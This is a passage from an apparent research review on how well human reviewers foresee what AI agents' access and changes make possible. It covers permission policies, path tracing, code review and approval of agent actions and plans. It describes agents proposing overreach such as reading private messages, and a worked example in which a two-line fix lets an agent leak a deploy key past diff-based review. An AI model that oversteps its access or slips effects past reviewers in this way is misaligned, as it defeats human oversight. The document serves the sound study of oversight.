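This estimate is less cautious than it appears, because the increase of six is a net figure. The reported significance level, p = 0.18, fits only one pattern of answers, in which ten of the 12 people who had been wrong, not half of them, corrected their answer and four people replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If participants had gained and lost correct answers at those rates on the other three questions, about 35 of the 41 would have been right each time without any help from the summary. The actual results are still better than that, but by roughly three to six people instead of eight to ten. The summary surely led to some of those ten corrections, so its real benefit is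 probably larger than this harsher calculation suggests, but its size is uncertain because of the order of the tasks.

Participants were also faster with the summary than with JSON. Their average time fell from 146.8 to 108.2 seconds for the audit and from 185.8 to 105.7 seconds for the comparison, although familiarity with the policies must explain part of this. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental demand at 5.17 with JSON and 3.27 with the summary, and 36 of the 41 preferred the summary. One participant wrote, "The diffs in JSON are hard to spot."

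Their confidence in the comparison rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of five, which suggests that many had known they were struggling with the JSON. The Windows screen may be more dangerous than the JSON because reviewers who misread it without noticing have no reason to ask for help. Reeder and colleagues report that many people who used the screen assumed they had completed Jana's task when they had not.

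The study is good evidence that a program can combine the rules for people and that people are glad to let it. Given the summary, the 41 participants had little to do except read it correctly, and nearly all of them did. None of them had to decide whether to approve anything, so the study doesn't show whether they would refuse the right requests. A periodic access review, for instance, also requires reviewers to judge whether the agent still needs the access it has.

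### Fixing a denied request

Administrators often change a policy because someone has been denied access. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators handle these complaints and found that they often grant too much access. In many cases this happened through trial and error, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to poor feedback from the software. If the error message shows only that access was denied, the administrator has to guess which of several rules is responsible.

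Trial and error is a poor way to set permissions. An administrator loosens one setting after another until the request succeeds, but success doesn't show whether the changes granted more access than necessary. Shen, Shan and Zhou add in *Multiview* that users report access they lack but rarely complain about access they should not have. They report that Xu and colleagues found a new security weakness in 38.1% of cases. Those cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they could not solve themselves, so the share may be lower in everyday work. The advice on such forums can also be poor. In one case Shen and colleagues describe, the most popular answer was to turn off a web server's access control altogether.

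Their program, Multiview, tries out changes that would let a refused request through, looks for those that grant the least access, and computes what else each one would make accessible. They tested it on 11 professionals and nine graduate students, who each worked on five problems modelled on real ones. For each problem, ten participants received Multiview's report and ten did not, and a security expert judged the fixes. Without the report, 44% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 2% (one fix in 50) with it.

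Different people solved each problem with and without the report, so learning cannot explain the difference, though it might in the PolicySummarizer study. But because the report also identified the faulty rule and suggested fixes, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from seeing the consequences.

In one problem, a student volunteer could not open this year's applications to a graduate programme because only admission officers had access to that folder. Four of the ten people without the report added the volunteer to the officers' group, which gave the volunteer access to the applications but also to financial records in other folders. One participant who had the report ignored the part that listed the consequences and made the same mistake.

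An agent can create the same situation whenever the system denies it access that its task seems to require. Adding the agent to a group that already has that access is a quick way to let the task succeed, but the task's success doesn't show what else the group can open.

### One policy at a time

The admissions problem is the closest these studies come to indirect reach. A single change gave the volunteer access to financial records that nobody had mentioned. But the volunteer inherited all of that access, in the sense used earlier for agents, from one group on one server, and a complete list of the group's permissions would have included the records.

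Participants in these experiments were mostly asked which requests a set of rules allows, and seldom how somebody could use one access to gain another. Suppose the file Wesley can write to is a script, and a scheduled job runs it every night with an administrator's rights. The grid would correctly show that Wesley can read and write the file, yet he could use the script to do anything the administrator can do. The people who misread Wesley's permissions got the first step of that path wrong, and the experiments did not test whether people who read them correctly would notice the second.

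PolicySummarizer has a similar limit. Its summaries describe which resources a policy gives access to, but not what those resources contain or which other programs use them. Vatsa and colleagues also acknowledge that real deployments may include features missing from their test policies, such as trust between cloud accounts. This trust lets an identity in one account act in another, and it is a common link in longer access paths.

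The error rates therefore do not carry over directly to chains. A person combining rules has to consider several statements at once, and an exception anywhere can change the answer. A reviewer can check a chain one link at a time, which might be easier if somebody has already laid out the links. Otherwise, the reviewer also has to find them.

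## Following long chains: experiments on tracing paths

Researchers who study network diagrams have tested an easier version of the reviewer's task. Participants see every link on the page and only have to follow lines from one point to another, without working out what another team's settings allow or which rule overrides another. People find even this hard in networks far smaller than a company's.

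### Fifty nodes can be too many

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. For each network, participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along the way, which numbered from one to six. They could also answer "unsure".

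The networks had two, four or six links for every node. Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a network reached 100 nodes with two links per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. In the networks with six links per node and at least 75 nodes, about one answer in six was right, which is no better than guessing.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues also recorded pupil size, heart rate and brain activity. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose as the networks got harder, then fell for the hardest ones, probably because people had stopped trying. The fall appeared even though the analysis left out the "unsure" answers, so some participants seem to have given up and answered anyway. The brain recordings were noisy, but Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in response times in *Stress in Graph Drawings*. Their 36 participants looked for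 shortest paths in networks of 10, 25 and 50 nodes and spent longest on the middle size. They were quicker but less accurate on the largest networks. If reviewers behave this way, a fast approval may mean either that the reviewer saw at once where the access led or that they gave up on working it out.

In some ways, these experiments overstate how hard tracing would be at work. Yoghourdjian and colleagues did not let participants click on a node to highlight its neighbours or follow a line with the mouse. Participants also had to find the shortest path, which means ruling out shorter ones, while a reviewer can object to an agent's access because of any path. In other ways, the experiments understate the difficulty. The lines had no direction, whereas a link in a permission graph usually runs one way, and the reviewer has to notice whether it stands for reading or writing. There was also always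 a path to find, so participants never had to establish that none existed.

### Long paths and crowded pictures

An earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues suggests that longer chains are harder to follow. They measured how long people took to find a shortest path, and the number of links on the path mattered most, followed by how straight it was. But their networks had only 42 nodes and few crossing lines, and 93% of the answers were correct. In the larger, denser networks that Yoghourdjian and colleagues used, path length was a poor guide to difficulty. The total number of nodes or the number of line crossings predicted difficulty much better.

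Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people in the easier experiment found the right path quickly, so its own features determined how long they took. In a crowded network, people follow many wrong paths first, and everything around the right one slows them down.

The results in Dawson's *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs* (2013) fit this explanation. Her networks had 75 nodes and 150 links, and path length was again the best predictor of how long people took. But once she accounted for the crossings on all the paths that people were likely to try, length no longer had a significant effect on the number of errors, while crossings and bends did. Length may still contribute to errors indirectly, because longer paths probably lead people past more crossings. These results suggest that a reviewer could follow the five links from the support agent to the billing password quite easily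 in a drawing that contained nothing else, but lose track of them in a map of the whole company.

The layout of the drawing matters too. Mooney and colleagues varied how closely the distance between two nodes on the page matched the number of steps between them. People found the right answer more often when the match was closer, although the benefit was less consistent with 50 nodes than with 10. The researchers expect the benefit to disappear in networks much larger than 100 nodes.

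### How people look for a path

To see how people search, Dawson had twelve students trace their progress with a pen on a tablet while looking for the shortest path between a red node and a blue one. They knew the path would have two, three or four links, and they had 90 seconds to find it. On average they succeeded in 58.7% of trials, and individual success rates ranged from 35% to 79%.

Participants tended to take whichever link pointed most directly at the target. This is reasonable on a road map, but position in a network diagram often means little. If the drawing places the runner in a far corner, a reviewer looking for a route from the help pages to the billing password may try the runner last. Participants also followed links that did not exist. A line that passed behind a node looked connected to it, and some people returned to the same false link several times even though Dawson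 had trained them to recognise such crossings.

They often retraced real paths that they had already ruled out, which Dawson links to the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. One participant admitted to looking at a path "more times than was helpful". The brain recordings by Yoghourdjian and colleagues may reflect the same strain on memory. In easy networks, the activity resembled that of people finding their way through a space. In hard ones, it looked more like step-by-step work in which people remember the best path so far and compare others with it, though this is a speculative reading of noisy data.

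Dawson's participants often abandoned a path one link before the maximum length. They could sometimes judge the last link from the corner of their eye without moving the pen to it, so stopping there doesn't necessarily show a limit on how many steps people think ahead. They also stopped when a path had gone past the target on the page. A reviewer could easily drop a permission chain where it leads away from the billing system, before it comes back.

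### Diagrams and tables of attacks

These networks had no subject matter, so a reviewer who understands the systems might do better. Security specialists use diagrams such as *attack graphs* to show how an attacker gets from one step to the next. In a common kind, the nodes are states of the system and the arrows are the attacker's actions. Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019), in *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, examined more than 180 published attack graphs and attack trees and counted over 70 ways of drawing the graphs alone. Few researchers had tested whether readers understood these diagrams.

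Many of the graphs also didn't show whether an attacker needs *all* the conditions that lead to a step or just one of them. In the documentation example, the agent needs both the billing password and a network connection that the database accepts. A drawing with one arrow from each to the database would look the same if either one were enough, so a reviewer could trace every arrow correctly and still be wrong about whether the agent can reach the database.

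A *fault tree*, an older kind of engineering diagram, does show these conditions, because it breaks a failure down into causes joined by "and" or "or". Even so, when Lallie and colleagues compared a fault tree with an attack graph they had adapted, people understood attacks better with the graph. *Improving Attack Graph Visual Syntax Configurations* (Sherzhanov, Atlam and colleagues, 2024) compared that graph with a new version that had brighter colours, different shapes and heavier lines, testing both on 37 experts and 46 non-experts. The new design did not significantly help the non-experts.

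Replacing diagrams with tables was a larger change and had a larger effect. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, compared the two formats in one study with 69 participants in Italy and Brazil and another with 83 in Italy. Most participants were students with limited knowledge of security. They answered questions such as which assets a particular incident could harm, or what was the worst consequence a hacker could cause. In the first study each person used either the diagram or the table, and in the second everyone used both, for different scenarios.

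| | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct items that participants found, first study | 89% | 73% |
| Share of correct items that participants found, second study | 88% | 68% |
| Share of participants' answers that were correct, first study | 86% | 80% |
| Share of participants' answers that were correct, second study | 92% | 82% |

The difference was greatest in omissions. People missed roughly three items in ten with a diagram, compared with just over one in ten with a table. These omissions are the dangerous errors for someone approving an agent. However, neither difference was statistically significant among the 21 Brazilian undergraduates.

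The tables gave each attack its own row, with the attacker, the weakness, the harm and the asset side by side. Whoever made the table had already traced the paths, so readers only had to find the right rows, much as PolicySummarizer's readers only had to read its summary. Many participants also used search or filter functions, which work well on tables. The hardest questions involved only two relationships, so the studies show that tables are good for looking up short chains, but they did not test how well people follow long ones.

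*From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026) came closer to the problem of finding every path. Gerritse showed 36 people the same attacks as a tree and as a graph. A tree breaks the attacker's goal into steps, some of them alternatives and others all required, and the reader has to combine these to work out the possible routes. The graph shows the routes one by one. In the most complex scenario, people listed the valid routes more completely with the graph, yet many preferred the tree, so companies should be careful about choosing a display based on reviewers' preferences.

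### What happens to small errors over five links

A simple calculation shows why length could still matter when somebody has removed all the clutter. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reviewer reads each link correctly with probability 0.9, and that a mistake about one link makes a mistake about another neither more nor less likely. The probability of reading all five links from the support agent to the billing password correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%. With ten links it would be 35%. To get five links right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to be right about each link 99% of the time. (Dawson's participants also succeeded about 59% of the time, but this is a coincidence. Their paths were shorter, and they had to find them.)

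The errors in this example mostly make access look safer than it is. If all five links are open, a reviewer who misreads even one as closed will dismiss the path, which happens 41% of the time. If one link is closed, the reviewer raises a false alarm only by misreading that link as open and reading the other four correctly, which happens about 7% of the time.

### Finding a path is harder than checking one

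This calculation assumes that someone gives the reviewer the chain, which leaves five links to read. If the reviewer has to find the chain and each node leads to three others, there are 363 links to read within five steps (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). Different routes often meet at the same node, but this reduces the work only if the searcher remembers which nodes are finished. A computer running breadth-first search keeps such a record, while Dawson's participants kept returning to nodes they had already visited. If the reviewer gives up before trying the right route half the time, the chance of finding the path falls from 59% to about 30%.

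Participants in these experiments also had information that the reviewer lacks. They could see where the path ended, so they could head towards it, and Dawson's participants often worked backwards from it as well. A reviewer who wants to know what an agent can reach starts with only the agent. They could work backwards from the billing password only if they had already thought of it as something to protect, and they would have to repeat the search for every other secret in the company.

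Several paths may also lead to the same place. If there are two separate five-link paths and the reviewer examines both, the chance of recognising at least one rises to 83%, and one is enough to justify refusing a request. But to make the access safe by closing the paths, the reviewer has to recognise both, and the chance of that is 35%.

### When one mistake leads to another

The 59% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. If each link has a 10% chance of error, the probability of reading all five correctly could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if they always do. Errors tend to occur together when they share a cause. For example, a reviewer who doesn't realise that automated jobs have their own access rights may misread both the link from the runner to the publishing role and the link from the role to the secrets store. Fatigue or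 a cluttered screen can also affect several links at once. Shared causes make 59% too pessimistic for a single chain, but they also lead the same reviewer to misread many chains.

Common causes of error matter more when a company adds a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss the path 41% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it only 17% of the time. Dawson's data give some reason to hope for such independence, since her participants searched quite differently. Only about 6% of the nodes examined in a given network were examined by all 12 participants.

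However, 93% of their pen movements fell in the area around the two highlighted nodes and their immediate neighbours. That was a sensible place to look, because every node on a path of two or three links is either an end of the path or next to one. But the middle of a five-link chain can lie well outside that area, and perhaps none of the 12 would have looked there. Reviewers can share false beliefs as well as search habits. At PocketOS, any number of colleagues who thought the token only managed web domains would have misread the same link.

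## Code review: effects outside the changed lines

Code reviewers have an advantage over people tracing lines in a diagram because the program itself contains many of the links, such as the names of the files it reads and the functions it calls. But reviewers seldom read the whole program. They read a *diff*, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. To notice an effect elsewhere, they have to look beyond the diff.

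### Two lines that could publish a key

Suppose the support agent finds that the help website doesn't show images stored in subfolders. It proposes the fix below, where a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one.

```
# images.py, changed
  def image_path(name):
-     return "images/" + os.path.basename(name)
+     return "images/" + name

# publish.py, unchanged, so not in the diff
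  for name in images_named_in(page):
      shutil.copy(image_path(name), "public/")
```

The old line discarded everything up to the last slash in a name, so "refunds/step1.png" became "step1.png" and the build looked in the wrong folder. The new line fixes this by keeping the whole name. But it also keeps a name like "../deploy.key", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". If a help page lists that name as an image, the build will copy deploy.key to the public website.

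To foresee this, the reviewer needs three facts that are not in the diff. The code that calls the function copies files to a public folder. The file names come from the text of the help pages, which the agent can edit. And a settings file makes the runner store a key in the parent folder before it builds the site. A reviewer who knows this type of attack might distrust the new line anyway, but could not tell from the diff whether there was anything to steal. The leak also requires a change to a help page, and that diff would show only the name of an image.

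The size of a diff is a poor guide to its effects. Updating an outside component can bring thousands of lines of unfamiliar code into the build, even if the diff shows only a new version number on one line. A new setting can switch on code that colleagues approved years ago, when nothing used it. Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, a textbook chapter on predicting the consequences of changes, mention that some of the most expensive programming errors known in 1983 each came from changing a single digit.

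Even when a change includes all the relevant code, the reviewer may have to move between files to understand it. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) examined 15 changes to popular Python projects and found 110 cases in which a reader had to read one function to understand another that called it. In 58 cases, the two functions were in different files. The researchers chose changes with many connected functions, so the figure may not hold for ordinary changes, and one researcher made all the judgments.

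### Predicting which parts a change will touch

Experienced developers tend to underestimate how much of a system a change will touch. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed an industrial project for four years. As part of their normal work on two releases, the developers predicted which classes each new requirement would make them change. (A class is a unit of code that combines data with the functions that use it.) Most of the classes they named did change, but so did many others. Jönsson and Lindvall later put the underestimate at a factor of three.

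The developers' predictions were thus accurate but badly incomplete. If a developer names ten classes and all of them change, along with 20 others, every prediction is correct but the list omits two thirds of the changed classes. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers were unaware of what they were good and bad at predicting, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the gaps.

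The developers made their predictions before the code existed, whereas a reviewer can see which files the author edited. The reviewer must still foresee how the unedited files will behave, as with publish.py. The project's figures do not measure how well people do that, but they do show that people who knew a system well, and whose job was to plan changes to it, overlooked much of what those changes would involve.

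### Defects that no single file explains

An experiment with students comes closer to the reviewer's task. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, analysed the defects that the students found hardest to detect when inspecting a program. Many were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software. For example, to check one short function, a reader had to know what three functions defined elsewhere did.

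Forty-seven computer science students inspected Java code without a prescribed method. Nine of the 20 defects were delocalised, meaning that students had to understand something outside the class they were inspecting. On average, 51% of the students found each of these, compared with 76% for the other 11 defects. The only two defects that nobody found were delocalised, but one of the others was found by every student, so having to look elsewhere does not always prevent a reader from finding a defect. The defects also differed in other ways, such as whether the code contained a mistake or lacked something it needed, which may explain part of the gap.

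Memory probably contributes to the difficulty, as it does when people trace paths in a diagram. A reviewer has to remember what one file does while reading another. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of how a file's position affects its review, cites an experiment in which reviewers' working memory correlated with how well they found delocalised defects.

Reviewers' attention also declines from one file to the next. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than one in the last. Common review tools list files alphabetically, so when a defect spans two files, their names can determine how far apart they appear and which one the reviewer reads while fresh.

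### What reviewers at Microsoft found difficult

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code, named by 44% of them. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, while more than twice as many suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, and five concerned security.

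The changes may have contained few defects, so these counts don't show how many the reviewers missed. The interviews are more informative. Many developers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and some admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious bugs. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review. One developer explained that judging even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more than the change.

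Familiarity affected what reviewers noticed as well as their speed. Among the programmers, 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was deeper and more detailed. This matters for indirect reach because an organisation usually picks a reviewer who knows the changed file, and someone who knows images.py well may never have opened the settings file that puts a key on the runner.

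When the Microsoft reviewers did not understand something, they often asked the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk in person. An agent can answer questions too, but it may not know how the rest of the company's systems use its code. The colleague who gave it the task may know even less, because they wrote none of the change.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

Reviewers may miss dangerous changes mainly because nobody asks them to look for danger. If so, the remedy is easy. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), which gave 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change had two security flaws. It wrote the user's password and email address to an error log in plain text when a database request failed, and it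 protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly.

Braz and colleagues assigned participants to four groups. The first just reviewed the code. The second received a definition of a security vulnerability and an instruction to focus on security. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist, which had 22 general questions for one group and seven questions that all applied to this change for the other.

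Only one of 33 people noticed the logged password without the instruction, compared with 19 of 41 who were given the instruction alone. Since the groups differed only in what the researchers told them, this is strong evidence that many people who could recognise the flaw were not looking for it. One participant who missed it admitted to concentrating on structure and readability.

The checklists brought no significant further improvement, although both included questions about the two flaws. People with the short list found the logged password exactly as often as those with the instruction alone. They found the MD5 flaw slightly more often, in 28 of 41 cases compared with 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

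*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment, which shows that prompts work much less well for some flaws. The 146 participants reviewed a change to a program that managed employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change allowed *SQL injection*, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which let users gain something they should not have. Both flaws came from a failure to check what the user had entered, and their remedies were similar.

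After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. The table adds those who found it on the second look to those who had already found it.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt | How the prompt worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | Different people, told to focus on security |
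| MD5 protecting passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | Different people, told to focus on security |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) | Same people, warned and given a second look |
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) | Same people, warned and given a second look |

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number. SQL injection has a recognisable form that textbooks teach, whereas a reviewer has to imagine what a user could do with a negative number to see the danger in it. Eight people who missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Like some of the policy auditors, they may have stopped looking once they found one problem.

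The same people reviewed the code twice, so some of the improvement could have come from reviewing it a second time. That probably didn't account for much, since nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time on the second review, although by then they were looking for something else.

Prompts also help less when reviewers lack the relevant knowledge. Most of those who missed MD5 despite the security instruction said they didn't have the knowledge or experience to recognise it. Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their success may have come from being more willing to report problems. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence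 that even reviews focused on security are not very effective.

### What a prompt cannot supply

These experiments give companies good reason to tell reviewers to consider security. The instruction helps most with flaws a reviewer can recognise from the lines on the screen, and less with flaws that require the reviewer to work out an attack. Braz and colleagues deliberately made the code in both experiments self-contained, so neither tested whether reviewers can spot an effect in another file or a sequence of steps through several systems.

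Some participants made assumptions about code they could not see. One who missed the MD5 flaw thought the method "could be configured in another part of the software". Another assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. Either assumption might be correct in a real company, and a reviewer would have to check.

Dunsmore and colleagues tested reading methods on delocalised defects in later experiments. In one, 69 students used a checklist, followed examples of how people would use the program, or read the code systematically. Systematic readers had to trace every reference to another class and write a short description of what each function did. Checklist users found the most defects on average, 7.3 out of 14, compared with 6.2 for systematic readers and 5.7 for those who followed examples. The differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

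But the systematic method seemed to do best on the delocalised defects, if a defect counts as found when more than 60% of the method's users found it. If that result is real, reviewers need to be alert and also follow references, which takes time. In an earlier experiment, 64 students did not find significantly more defects overall with a similar method than with unguided reading.

For the image example, a specific prompt would probably be most useful, such as "find out what calls this function and what files it can reach". That might lead a reviewer to publish.py. It would help less with the settings file, which the reviewer might not know about or be allowed to open. A prompt could name that file only if its author already knew about the connection.

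### People and AI reviewing AI-written code

Much of the code that people now review comes from language models. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) reports a survey in which the largest group of respondents, 37%, said that models had written between 31% and 60% of the code they reviewed. The researchers also worked with 17 practitioners to design better ways of reviewing AI-written changes that span several files. This shows that practitioners regard such changes as a distinct problem, but the design exercise did not measure how many defects they miss.

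Recent experiments have focused on whether people treat code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with planted faults. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the original code. The label led participants to spend more time on the code but not to examine it more closely.

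In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code and rated their quality, readability and security. A line in the description of each change stated whether its author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the statement about AI did not.

Both experiments suggest that an "AI-generated" label is a weak safeguard, since reviewers do not seem to become much more thorough when they see one. But the experiments used separate files or snippets, so they did not test whether reviewers detect a dangerous connection between files that an agent has changed. Labelling human-written code as AI-generated also does not reproduce the large changes that an agent can make quickly.

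AI reviewers are a possible remedy. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests them on bugs that developers confirmed, giving each reviewer the change that introduced the bug and access to the whole repository as it was at the time. Counting only its five highest-ranked comments, the best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they found afterwards.

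The second figure is impressive because those bugs had escaped whatever review took place before the change was accepted. It does not show that AI reviewers are better than people, since this group contains only bugs that people had missed. The AI reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Being able to read every file in the repository does not guarantee that they connect the relevant ones.

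*PROBE* (2026) found a similar weakness when coding agents searched whole repositories for bugs, with no particular change to examine. The best of ten models found 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. Most of the bugs the agents reported were real, but a disproportionate share were local faults, such as wrong arithmetic. The maintainers' fixes more often involved the functions a program offers to outside users or incomplete handling of input. An AI reviewer can therefore add a great deal to a human review and still be weakest on some of the effects that people also find hard to see.

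### Showing reviewers the connections

A tool could show reviewers connected code so that they don't have to find it themselves. Gyawali and colleagues built one that arranges a change by its *call graph*, a map of which functions call which. It starts with a function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on, regardless of which files they are in.

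Seven people with code review experience, three professional engineers and four academic researchers, tried the tool on one change and GitHub's ordinary display on another. The tool helped them get an overview and move through the code with less searching and scrolling. But some found it disorienting when the same function appeared in several places, and changes outside functions, such as imports of other components, were easier to overlook.

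That experiment concerned navigation and did not show whether people would find more defects. Researchers often ask for opinions instead of measuring this. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) describes a tool that shows reviewers how risky each part of a change is. The tool's developers tested it on seven prepared changes and asked users how readable, understandable and practical it was. Such ratings are useful to a designer, but people do not always prefer the display that helps them most, as Gerritse found with attack diagrams.

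The call-graph tool would also miss the important link in the image example, because it builds its map from the functions that a change edits, and the agent did not edit publish.py. A larger map could include every function in the repository, but Gyawali and colleagues note that users of an earlier visual tool found its graph harder to read as changes grew. Even the complete call graph would show only that publish.py calls the image function. It would not show the line in a settings file that puts the key on the runner, or the GitHub permission that lets the support agent name the key in a help page.

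## Approving an agent's actions and plans

Someone who approves an agent's actions or plans usually has less to read and less time than a code reviewer. Experiments on these approvals are the closest evidence on whether people foresee what an agent will cause. In some experiments the harm was explicit in the request, but in others reviewers could recognise it only by relating the request to something else, such as an earlier step or a rule about how the agent works.

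### Seven actions nobody had asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the easier case. In the study, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain words, including the amount, data or recipient involved.

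Participants worked under one of three permission designs. The first group of 34 allowed or denied every action. The second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions a language model had flagged beforehand, which included all seven cases of overreach. The other 35 first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and "ask" meant that the assistant would come back to them with a request.

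The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked. The last column covers only people whose own rule was "ask".

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Asked about flagged actions | Asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
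| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreach. Without the airport call, which many people would probably welcome, the figure was 32%. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, since someone who thinks travel insurance is worth $12 has not misjudged anything by buying it.

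More worryingly, some approvals conflicted with participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them whether an assistant should do things like these on its own, only after asking, or never. The people with their own rules later received 56 requests for the kinds of overreach they had said an assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. Yan cannot say why. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case. The wording also differed. In the earlier questions, Yan pointed out that nobody had asked for the action, but the later request was only "Read your private messages", so participants had to notice for themselves that this had nothing to do with their trip.

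This is evidence that people do not always refuse an unwelcome outcome they can see. The study did not test foresight, because every request stated its full effect and no action made another possible. If the support agent asked to upload two files to the documentation repository, a description in Yan's style would be accurate and the upload would fit the task of correcting a help page, so a participant who compared the request with the task perfectly would approve it.

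### Rules that handed the decision back

The group that wrote standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). On average, each person with rules let through about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions. The rules group also blocked less than the group with flagged actions, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

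Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The assistant proposed 245 overreach actions to this group. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run automatically, and the other 199 went to participants as requests. Participants approved 133 of these requests, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out.

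This group's high approval rate is partly due to the "never" rules, which removed requests that cautious people would have refused. But that cannot explain the whole difference. If participants had received those 31 requests and refused every one, they would still have approved 133 of 230, or 58%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Uneven recruitment doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Yan first assigned people at random and later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, but the gap was 25 points in the original sample, which included just 16 people with rules. Writing rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them, but Yan did not test this, and all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

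Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private data, which is understandable because anyone who writes a rule has to predict what it will cover. Every private-data action in the simulation turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but the participants could not have known that in advance. A head of support who writes rules for an agent has the same difficulty and even less information, because a rule about "editing files" doesn't specify that some of those files are scripts.

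### Plans that look right

Reviewing a plan might be easier than reviewing actions one at a time, because the reviewer sees all the steps together before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model whose mistakes were useful for the study. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action.

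He and colleagues varied two kinds of involvement across four groups of about 60 people. Half the participants could edit the plan, and half had to accept it. Separately, half approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, while the others let it run. Three of the six plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and an answer counted as right if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

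In each group, between 75% and 97% of participants answered correctly for the sound plans, and between 3% and 27% did for the flawed ones. The average over all six tasks was 50%, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan without reading it. Being able to edit the plan or approve the actions did not significantly improve people's judgment of any flawed plan. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

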